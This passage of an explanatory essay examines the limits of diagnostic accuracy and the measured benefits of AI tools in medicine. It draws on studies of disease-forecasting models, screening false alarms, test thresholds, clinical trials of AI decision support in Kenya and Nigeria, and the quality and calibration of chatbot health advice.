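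Delphi-2M forecasts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a long-term British health study (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, 2025). Its average AUC was 0.76 for a person's next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When it simulated people's health after age 60, 17% of the diagnoses it predicted for the first year were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for forecasts based only on age and sex. After 20 years, fewer than 14% were correct.

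A single blood marker, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did from the whole medical history.

Analysis of medical records has not reached its limit either. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained three models, called Comet, on the records of 118 million American patients. The largest used about 200 times as much computing power as the smallest. Forecasts generally improved with size, and on most tasks the improvement had not levelled off. The limit on forecasts from this kind of record is therefore probably higher than the accuracy the largest model achieved.

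Sleep recordings are an example of the second way. Sleep laboratories record brain waves, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing all night, but doctors often reduce the recording to the number of breathing disturbances per hour, as *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* notes. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) used the full recordings of about 65,000 people to train a model called SleepFM. They tested how well SleepFM could forecast 1,041 conditions from one night's recording, and compared it with two other methods. The table gives the average AUC over six years for three groups of diseases.

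| Diseases | Age, sex, body mass and ethnicity | Sleep recording, no pretraining | SleepFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Cancers | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The model in the middle column had the same design as SleepFM and used the same kind of recordings, but it had not first learned the general structure of sleep from unlabelled data. Its forecasts were hardly better than those made without any sleep data. The recordings had raised the limit, but only SleepFM, which had learned that structure first, got closer to it.

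These results come mostly from people whom doctors had referred for a sleep study, not from the general population. Thapa and colleagues counted a disease as new if its first diagnosis came more than seven days after the recording. Some of these patients probably already had the disease when they were recorded, so SleepFM may partly have been detecting undiagnosed illness.

### Diminishing returns

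In *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine*, Rosenthal and Sabuncu warn that better measurement may bring smaller and smaller gains. For example, they expect sensors with ten times the resolution to extend weather forecasts by three to five days. The study they cite, *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, examined uncertainty about the present state of the atmosphere, not sensor resolution. That uncertainty also depends on how well forecasters combine their observations. In the study, useful forecasts reached about ten days ahead, and cutting the uncertainty to a tenth added up to five days.

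The gain is small because errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day and a half, cutting the initial error to a tenth gives about five more days before it grows to its original size (1.5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 5). Gaining another five days would require cutting the initial error to a hundredth of its original size.

Recent work has raised doubts about where the limit on weather forecasting lies. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts by an AI weather model until each forecast matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86% on average, and in a subset adjusted over longer periods, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days. But the adjustments required knowing the later weather, and the same starting conditions reduced another model's errors by at most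 21%. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they adjusted the model instead and got a similar improvement. An improved forecast therefore doesn't show whether the original error came from the data or the model. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they change both at once, so comparisons like the one in the sleep study are valuable.

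Forecasts of disease may resemble weather forecasts when small differences in the body grow over time. Diagnosis has diminishing returns for a simpler reason. Each test leaves fewer errors for the next one to remove. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the second test removed 34 errors and a third would remove about 12. Rosenthal and Sabuncu expect more powerful MRI scanners to improve diagnosis too, but at great expense and possibly by less with each upgrade.

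### One sick person in 1,000

A test that works well in a clinic can produce mostly false alarms when few of the people tested have the disease. Each row of the table assumes that 100,000 people take a test. The first row uses the test from the earlier example, and the other two use PANDA's published figures. The disease affects 1 in 1,000 people in the first two rows and is rarer in the last.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
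|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 92.9% and 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 100 | 48% |
| 92.9% and 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 8.5% |

In all three rows, a person who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick, so the test alone doesn't raise the limit of accuracy. But it can be useful, because it picks out a small group in which a second, better test can find the disease.

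Doctors in the Chinese city of Ningbo use PANDA in this way. Wang reports that since November 2024 it has analysed more than 180,000 scans and raised about 1,400 alerts. Doctors reviewed the flagged scans and decided that about 300 needed follow-up, and the hospital found about two dozen cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. That is about one cancer for every 60 alerts, or for every 12 cases that needed follow-up. Nobody knows how many cancers PANDA missed. The alerts were more frequent than a specificity of 99.9% would suggest, but some were for pancreatitis, which is a real abnormality of the pancreas.

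Reviewing a scan again does not harm the patient, but the next steps may. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, told Wang that hundreds of people in Ningbo may have feared they had pancreatic cancer and had expensive, invasive tests before learning that they were healthy.

Looking for several diseases at once can reduce the share of false alarms, because more of the people tested will have at least one of them. Another ECG program, rECHOmmend, looks for any of several structural heart diseases. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools for the Screening of Structural and Valvular Heart*, 42% of the program's alarms were true at a sensitivity of 90%.

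### Diseases that would never have done harm

Even a correct positive result can leave a patient worse off. Some tumours grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Finding one is overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a disease that would never have harmed the patient. It counts as a success in a study of accuracy, although the patient may have an unnecessary operation and years of needless worry.

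Usually nobody can tell which patients these are. PANDA found a tumour in Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer who had come to the hospital for a diabetes check-up. It was a neuroendocrine tumour, which is rarer and less aggressive than the usual pancreatic cancer, and a surgeon removed it. The operation may have saved his life, or the tumour might never have caused him problems, and no test could show which after it was removed.

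More sensitive tests are likely to increase overdiagnosis, because they find smaller and milder abnormalities. Overdiagnosis also depends on how disease is defined. For example, EchoNext's definition of structural heart disease includes a heart wall at least 1.3 centimetres thick, and some people with a wall just over that threshold may never become ill from it. To measure how much overdiagnosis a screening program causes, researchers would have to follow comparable screened and unscreened groups for years.

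### When a test is worth doing

In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave a rule for deciding whether to test. The doctor has three options, which are to do nothing, to treat at once, or to test and treat only if the result is positive. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient, H the harm of treating a healthy one, and C the harm of the test itself. Testing is the best option if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds:

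Lower threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + C] / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

Upper threshold = [specificity × H − C] / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Below the lower threshold, the disease is so unlikely that testing would do more harm than good. Above the upper threshold, it is so likely that the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would too often be wrong.

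Suppose again that a missed disease is ten times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so B is 10 and H is 1. For a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the thresholds depend on the harm of the test as follows.

| Harm of the test (C) | Test if the probability of disease is between |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% and 49% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% and 38% |
| 0.5 | 6% and 23% |
| 0.8 | Never |

Suppose a test has a harm of 0.2, a fifth of the harm of an unnecessary treatment, and 10% of the 1,000 patients are sick. The first test is worth doing because 10% lies between the thresholds of 2.8% and 38%. Afterwards, the 135 patients who test positive have a 67% probability of disease, which is above the upper threshold, and the 865 who test negative have a 1.2% probability, which is below the lower one. A careful doctor will therefore treat the first group, reassure the second and order no more tests, even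 though 45 of the treated patients are healthy and 10 of the reassured ones are sick.

Retesting the 865 patients who tested negative, for example, would do more harm than good. A second, independent test would find 9 of the 10 sick patients among them and so prevent 90 units of harm, but the testing would do 173 units of harm and treating the new false alarms would add about 43. For the 135 patients who tested positive, a second test would not change the decision to treat. Even if it were negative, the probability of disease would still be 17%, and treatment does more good than harm above 9%.

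With acceptable tests, the limit of accuracy for these patients is 94.5%. A second test for everyone would raise it to about 98%, and five tests would raise it to 99.8%, but the patients would be worse off. With any test that does some harm, the doctor should stop at some point before certainty, because as the diagnosis becomes more certain, another test has less to correct but does the same harm. The cost of tests limits accuracy in the same way once someone decides how much an avoided error is worth, as in the simulated cases where MAI-DxO's accuracy rose with its spending on tests.

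AI can change when it makes sense to stop testing by making tests less harmful. Running EchoNext on an existing ECG, or PANDA on an existing scan, adds almost no direct harm, so it can be worth doing even when disease is less likely. But false alarms and the risks of follow-up tests still count. Doctors also don't always stop at the right point. Beauchamp and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 30% of laboratory testing is inappropriate, including tests that doctors should have ordered but didn't.

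### Waiting as a test

A doctor can also learn more by waiting, because diseases that look alike at first often develop differently. Waxler and colleagues measured this for nine diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts and nine rheumatic diseases. They used the Comet model to predict which of the nine diseases in a group each patient would be diagnosed with, and repeated the forecast at several points in the year before the diagnosis. The forecasts generally improved as the diagnosis approached. For most of the diseases, the model assigned a risk of at least 10% to the correct diagnosis in more than a quarter of patients weeks ahead, and in more than half by the last forecast.

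How early the signs appeared depended on the disease. Comet identified many patients with cancer, chronic viral hepatitis or alcoholic liver disease much earlier than the rest. For acute pancreatitis, which begins suddenly, it did hardly better than chance until the day of the diagnosis. Part of the improvement may have come from the doctors' own suspicions, since a new liver scan in the record shows that somebody suspected liver disease. Waxler and colleagues note that their analysis cannot separate these suspicions from what the tests themselves found.

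Waiting delays treatment for patients who are sick. Suppose a patient has a 17% probability of disease, and a few days of waiting would reveal as much as the test in the example. Treating such patients immediately means treating five healthy people for every sick one. Waiting avoids most of this unnecessary treatment, but a few sick patients will still look healthy at the end of the wait. With the same values for benefit and harm, waiting is better than treating immediately if the delay reduces a sick patient's benefit from treatment by less than about 39%.

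A delay of a few days usually does little harm if the patient has a mild cough. But if a feverish child may have meningococcal disease, a delay of hours can remove most of the benefit of treatment, so the doctor has to act while the diagnosis is still uncertain.

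## How much could patients gain from AI in diagnosis?

New tests can raise the limit of accuracy, but patients also gain when their doctors get closer to the existing limit. How much they gain this way depends on how many errors are avoidable, how many of those an AI system would correct, and how often doctors follow its advice. In the clinics that have tried such systems, clinicians ignored much of the advice, and no trial has yet shown a clear improvement in patients' health.

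### A formula for the benefit

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, combines the three quantities:

Relative fall in errors = avoidable share × share of avoidable errors the system would correct × share of cases in which doctors seek and follow its advice

The avoidable share is the fraction of today's errors that would disappear if every diagnosis were as good as the available information allows. If doctors misdiagnose 20% of patients and the Bayes error is 4%, the avoidable share is 80%. Suppose an AI system would correct half of the avoidable errors if doctors always followed its advice, and they follow it in 60% of cases. Errors then fall by 24%, from 20% of patients to about 15%. The table shows the reduction under other assumptions.

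| Avoidable share | Share the system would correct | Advice sought and followed | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 24% |
| 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 12% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| 60% | 90% | 90% | 49% |

With the mediocre system in the first three rows, lowering the avoidable share from 80% to 60% reduces the benefit by 6 percentage points, while halving the use of the system reduces it by 12. With the excellent and widely used system in the last two rows, the same change in the avoidable share reduces the benefit by 16 points. The limit of accuracy therefore matters most when the system is good and doctors use it. Until then, a hospital can gain more by getting doctors to act on good advice than by measuring the limit exactly.

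The formula leaves out errors that the system causes. Suppose doctors make 200 errors in 1,000 visits and the system corrects 48 of them, the 24% in the first row. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 800 correct diagnoses, and doctors change 60% of those, they make 24 new errors, so total errors fall by only 12%. The formula also assumes that doctors are as likely to follow bad advice as good. If they can tell the two apart, the benefit is larger.

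### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a physician. In early 2025 it gave a tool called AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red signal but could overrule it.

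*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult, a clinical decision support tool. Physicians rated the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the seven-week main period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, which implies diagnostic error rates of roughly 35% without it and 29% with it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

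In the first month, before the main period, diagnostic errors fell by only 6%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians using the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the tool ran silently, without showing its alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how they ranked in responding to alerts. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20%, against 40% in the comparison group.

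If we take this to mean that clinicians acted on about half of the useful advice, the other two terms of the formula must multiply to about 32%, because half of that is 16%. For example, 80% of the errors might have been avoidable, with the tool correcting 40% of those, or 40% might have been avoidable, with the tool correcting 80%. We can't tell which from the study. In either case, acting on all the useful advice would have doubled the benefit. The calculation is rough because the red alerts also concerned patients' histories, tests and treatment.

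The tool also missed errors. The physicians found a diagnostic error in about 20% of visits where its final signal on the diagnosis was green. Some of these judgments may be wrong, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement).

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial of AI Consult, without special incentives to use it. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The third term of the formula could therefore be anywhere from about 20% to 77%, depending on how much it helps to follow an alert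 partly. The experts thought the clinician's response to the alert was justified in only 28% of cases.

AI Consult can prevent serious errors when clinicians respond to it. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who listened to an infant's heart and heard a whooshing sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. Such a miss would have been avoidable with acceptable tests, since listening with a stethoscope is quick and harmless.

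### Better diagnoses or better notes?

The physicians who rated the Nairobi visits saw only the written records. AI Consult also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, and a diagnosis may look more convincing when the notes support it well.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem in a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient, wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient. Afterwards the physician compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one. (A software fault spoiled the random order at first, so these ratings cover only the later patients.)

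The health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of their plans and the prescriptions in 54%, and said that the feedback improved care in 95% of visits. The physicians disagreed. They thought that 43% of the original plans lacked an important diagnosis and 19% contained a wrong or unnecessary one. Neither figure changed noticeably in the revised plans, though these omitted slightly fewer medicines.

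Academic doctors who read the records of 59 of the patients were much more favourable, finding an error in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had examined these patients found errors in 93% and 90%, and the difference between those two figures could be due to chance. Abaluck and colleagues had picked patients with severe or changed ratings, so these percentages don't apply to all patients, but they show how much the verdict can depend on whether the reviewer has met the patient. The academic doctors may also have known more about long-term risks, particularly from high blood pressure.

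Laboratory tests gave a more objective check. About 11% of the patients tested had anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells or of the protein that carries oxygen in them. After the model's advice, health workers wanted to test 14.5% of patients for anaemia instead of 9.1%, but they would still have missed nearly every case, as the physicians did. A simple, acceptable blood test would have prevented these errors, but the extra tests would mostly have gone to patients without anaemia.

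The health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Following more of the advice might therefore have added errors about as fast as it removed them. The model's advice improved when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the health workers and the physicians.

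These results make the 16% from Nairobi less certain, because nobody there examined the patients a second time. They don't prove that the improvement in Nairobi was only in the patients' records, since the Nigerian health workers had less training, used a different tool, and saw many patients whom they would normally have referred to a physician.

### From fewer errors to better health

Correcting a diagnosis may not improve a patient's health if the disease has no treatment, if the correct and incorrect diagnoses lead to the same treatment, or if the patient would have recovered anyway. Correctly diagnosing an untreatable disease can still help a patient plan for the future or bring a long series of tests to an end, but a trial that counts only recoveries will not detect these benefits.

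Sometimes a treatment exists but the patient doesn't get it. In the randomised trial in Kenya, 285 patients across the two groups were newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, and 59 of them, about one in five, started treatment. Some of the rest may have had good reasons to wait, such as a plan to measure their blood pressure again. A more accurate diagnosis would have made little difference to the untreated patients who had no such reason.

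The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups were spread differently across clinics, so Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician. They estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Yet when experts reviewed 2,000 of the records, the odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool. The earlier study also found no statistically significant difference in how patients fared. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the comparison group were not feeling better, but about 60% of patients had not answered.

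A modest effect on health would be hard to detect in trials of this size. Suppose the system that corrects 48 of 200 errors in 1,000 visits causes no new ones, half of its corrections change the treatment, and one in ten of those changes prevents a treatment failure. Then 2.4 patients in 1,000 benefit. If 20 in 1,000 would otherwise have had a treatment failure, a trial would need about 100,000 patients to detect the improvement reliably. The Kenyan trial's result makes a large benefit unlikely, but with 9,347 patients analysed, it can't rule out a small one.

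Even a small benefit could be worth having, because the model cost 4 US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents. However, the 4 cents do not include the full cost of running the system. The effect in richer countries is unknown. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* includes a statement from the researchers that standards of care in those countries are already high, which may leave fewer errors to correct.

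### What doctors would have done otherwise

The benefit of an AI system also depends on what patients would have without it. European regulators have cleared a language model called Prof. Valmed for use in diagnosis. In a randomised trial described in MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway tried to diagnose three rheumatic diseases from written cases. One case was a 61-year-old man with hearing loss, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes, who had Cogan syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease. The trial did not test care for real patients.

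Half of the physicians used Prof. Valmed. The other half could consult anything except language models, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah. Both groups also answered before using any help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results.

| Group | Correct without help | Correct with help | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
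| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Other resources | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

Errors fell by 14% with Prof. Valmed and by 15% with ordinary resources. Without a control group, readers could have credited the software with an improvement that doctors can also get by looking things up. Trusting the software more would not have helped, because on its own it was right in 33.3% of attempts. The limiting factor was its ability to correct errors. However, the study covered only three rare diseases. The doctors with Prof. Valmed also finished in less than half the time, and they could use the time saved to question a patient further or see another one.

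Google's study of its chatbot AMIE took place in a real clinic but had no comparison group. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, analysed 98 patients in Boston who described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Their doctors received the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen the list established the final diagnosis from the patient's record. That diagnosis, or one very close to it, was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75%, and somewhere on the list in 90%.

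These are good results for a program that had only a conversation to work from. For 52 of the patients, however, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm it. The doctor may have read AMIE's list before making that judgement, so some of the agreement may be due to AMIE's influence. Independent physicians who compared AMIE's diagnoses with the doctors' rated the two sets about equally good, but the study can't show whether AMIE helped the doctors make fewer errors.

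Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors who had read the chatbot's conversation with the patient found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors completed, they said they had no chance to review the conversation before the appointment.

The British trial TRICORDER shows how a useful device can fail to change the total number of diagnoses. It randomly assigned general practices either to receive an AI stethoscope, which listens for signs of heart disease, or to continue as usual. Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* reports that the technology worked well but did not significantly increase diagnoses of heart failure. The practices that received it recorded 12,725 examinations among about 700,000 registered patients. Most of those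 patients had no reason to have their hearts examined, but with so few examinations, an effect on the whole group would be hard to detect. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, adds that an AI stethoscope has to do better than a doctor using an ordinary stethoscope and their own intelligence.

### Large gains without perfection

Microsoft's Dominic King and Harsha Nori argue in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) that patients could gain a lot from AI diagnosis. They cite MAI-DxO's large lead over doctors on difficult published cases, and argue that a doctor must choose between a generalist's breadth and a specialist's depth, while a program can have both. A program can also reach people who have no doctor, and Microsoft's consumer products already handle more than 50 million health-related sessions a day. They acknowledge that they had not yet tested MAI-DxO on everyday illnesses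 and that it was not approved for clinical use.

The disappointing trials are weak evidence against this view. AI Consult used GPT-4o, and newer models make far fewer errors on the same simulated tasks. If a better model corrects 80% of avoidable errors instead of 40%, the benefit doubles even if clinicians follow its advice no more often.

Others argue that AI will never "solve" medicine. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of predictability in medicine* attributes this to missing data, models that simplify the body, and chance. Dr. Schwamm, quoted in The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026), says that AI depends on the data it receives about the patient and cannot extract them itself. AMIE partly overcomes this limit by interviewing patients, but it cannot press on a painful abdomen. The physician Andrew Parsons argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very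 good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job, and deciding what to do about it is the other half. The AMIE study supports him, since the independent physicians rated AMIE's plans for tests and treatment as less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors' plans.

AI could greatly reduce misdiagnosis and still leave medicine far from solved. If doctors misdiagnosed 20 of every 100 patients and 60% of these errors were avoidable, a perfect system whose advice doctors always followed would prevent 12 wrong diagnoses and leave eight.

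AI could therefore benefit many patients despite the limit on diagnostic accuracy. Singh's estimate that 12 million US adults experience a diagnostic error each year counts only avoidable errors. If an AI system could correct half of these errors when doctors followed its advice, and they followed it 60% of the time, it would spare 3.6 million people an error each year, regardless of how many other errors are unavoidable.

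A system can outperform doctors and still make many mistakes. In the Boston emergency study, o1 beat both physicians at triage but missed one diagnosis in three.

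## How should an AI system give advice when the diagnosis cannot be settled?

A chatbot that answers a patient at home usually has less information than o1 had in the Boston emergency study. It doesn't have the patient's vital signs or a nurse's note, it cannot examine the patient or order a blood test, and it learns of a symptom only if the patient mentions it. The limit on its accuracy is therefore usually lower than it would be for the same patient in a clinic, and many conversations must end without a settled diagnosis. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

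### What people tell a chatbot and what they take from it

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they were considering and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly chosen groups each had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

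When the models received the full scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. These participants chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. When a model did mention one, participants left it out of their final answer at least half the time.

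The first loss came partly from missing information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opening messages were incomplete, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those conversations. The models could also be inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

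The second loss occurred because the models listed possible conditions but gave people little help in choosing between them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed themselves, 39% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy in conversation. The participants were also acting. A real patient can describe a pain that a script leaves out, but may be too frightened or confused to describe it well.

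### Error rates in answers to the public

Other studies rate the chatbot's answers without measuring what patients do with them. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians led an evaluation of 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 questions. Depending on the chatbot, 22% to 43% of the answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

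*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at a US university in autumn 2024 in which 34 people asked four models about real or imagined health concerns. Physicians rated 76% of the 212 answers as valid, and 85% of GPT-4o's answers. Only one physician rated each answer, so we can't tell how often a second would have disagreed.

HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation-prone health topics* (2026) reports a higher figure from a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, in which experts found problems in 49.6% of answers. But the researchers designed their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), so this is not an error rate for everyday use.

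Newer chatbots did better on a narrow topic, a wrist injury. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reports inaccurate or misleading statements in eight of 44 answers. None of the eight came from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no answer was potentially harmful.

### Errors that a question could prevent

A chatbot can give bad advice because it gets a medical fact wrong or because it lacks a fact about the patient. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* has an example of each. One chatbot recommended giving water to infants, which is unsafe whatever else the parent might have said. Another suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. Better training could prevent the first error, but preventing the second may require asking the patient a question. Because asking is easy, the second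 error is avoidable with acceptable tests.

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information matters by removing one kind at a time from written cases. The model Llama 3.3's accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without laboratory results, 16.6 without imaging, 7.2 without symptoms and 7.1 without the physical examination. Someone at home can describe their symptoms but often has none of the other three.

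Their system, MedClarify, lists the possible diagnoses with probabilities, drafts several questions, and asks the one with the highest expected information gain:

Expected information gain = entropy of the diagnosis now − average entropy after the answer

When all of these kinds of information were hidden at the start, MedClarify was 26.9 percentage points more accurate than a model that answered immediately. It was only 5.7 points more accurate than a version that asked questions without this calculation, so most of the gain came from asking questions at all. In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest that had lasted an hour. The simpler version asked ten questions, mostly about the heart and lungs, and diagnosed a heart problem. MedClarify also asked about vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

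The "patient" that MedClarify questioned was another program with access to the clinical record, so it could answer questions about laboratory results that a person at home could not. MedClarify asked roughly nine questions per case, and some real users would stop before answering them all.

Expected information gain can also favour the wrong question. Suppose a patient's chest pain has a 50% probability of being reflux, 48% of being a strained muscle and 2% of being a heart attack. A question that perfectly identified reflux would remove 1 bit of uncertainty, while one that perfectly identified a heart attack would remove only 0.14 bits. The second question matters much more, because the other two conditions can wait. MedClarify adjusts for how closely diseases are related, but a chatbot also needs to consider how dangerous they are.

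### What a useful answer contains

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six models on written cases. In one case, the symptoms suggested diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but the patient gave no measurements. The models typically told the patient that it looked like ketoacidosis and advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or there was no way to check. This advice is useful before the diagnosis is settled because it covers both possible results and the possibility of getting no result.

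The same approach works when the dangerous disease is less likely. Suppose a 58-year-old man writes that he has felt burning behind his breastbone on and off for two weeks. The probabilities below are invented.

| Part of the answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | Of 100 people with this description, about 85 have acid reflux, 10 have angina (too little blood reaching the heart) and 5 have something else. |
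| Dangerous possibility | Angina can lead to a heart attack, and feeling better after an antacid does not rule it out. |
| Best question | Does it start when you climb stairs and stop when you rest? |
| Best test | A doctor can test your heart during exercise or scan its arteries. |
| When to get help | Call an ambulance if the pain comes on at rest and lasts more than a few minutes, or if you sweat or feel breathless. Otherwise see a doctor in the next day or two. |

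If 80% of people with angina would answer yes to the question about stairs, and 10% of people without it would, a yes raises the probability of angina from 10% to 47%. A no lowers it to about 2%. Neither answer settles the diagnosis, but a yes is a good reason to see a doctor today, because missing angina is much worse than making an unnecessary appointment.

The last row of the table matters most if the patient decides to wait. Waiting works as a test only if the patient knows which changes to look for and how soon to act on them.

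### Are the stated probabilities right?

Figures such as "10 in 100" help patients only if they are calibrated. To check this, researchers group a system's answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group are correct.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 20 points |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is 10 points, all due to overconfidence in the first group. A system with no gap can still be useless, like the program in the earlier example that ignored the test and gave everyone a 10% probability of disease. Calibration also depends on who is asking. A system calibrated on hospital patients will tend to overestimate serious disease in people at home, because it is rarer among them.

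The Brier score measures calibration and usefulness together. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the diagnosis was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and a system always gets the best expected score by stating its honest probability. For example, if a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, a system that states 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one that claims certainty can expect 0.30.

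There is little evidence on how well chatbots that advise patients are calibrated, but they appear to be poorly calibrated. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had each chatbot judge the urgency of 112 written psychiatric cases on a four-level scale and rate its own confidence. The chatbots rated their confidence as "high" in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency. Only about 53% of all answers were correct, so at most 56% of the high-confidence answers can have been correct.

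Some of those errors may reflect disputed reference answers, since pairs of clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Nobody can calculate a calibration error from "high" either, because it isn't a number. But when a system gives nearly every answer the same rating, patients can't use it to decide which answers to doubt.

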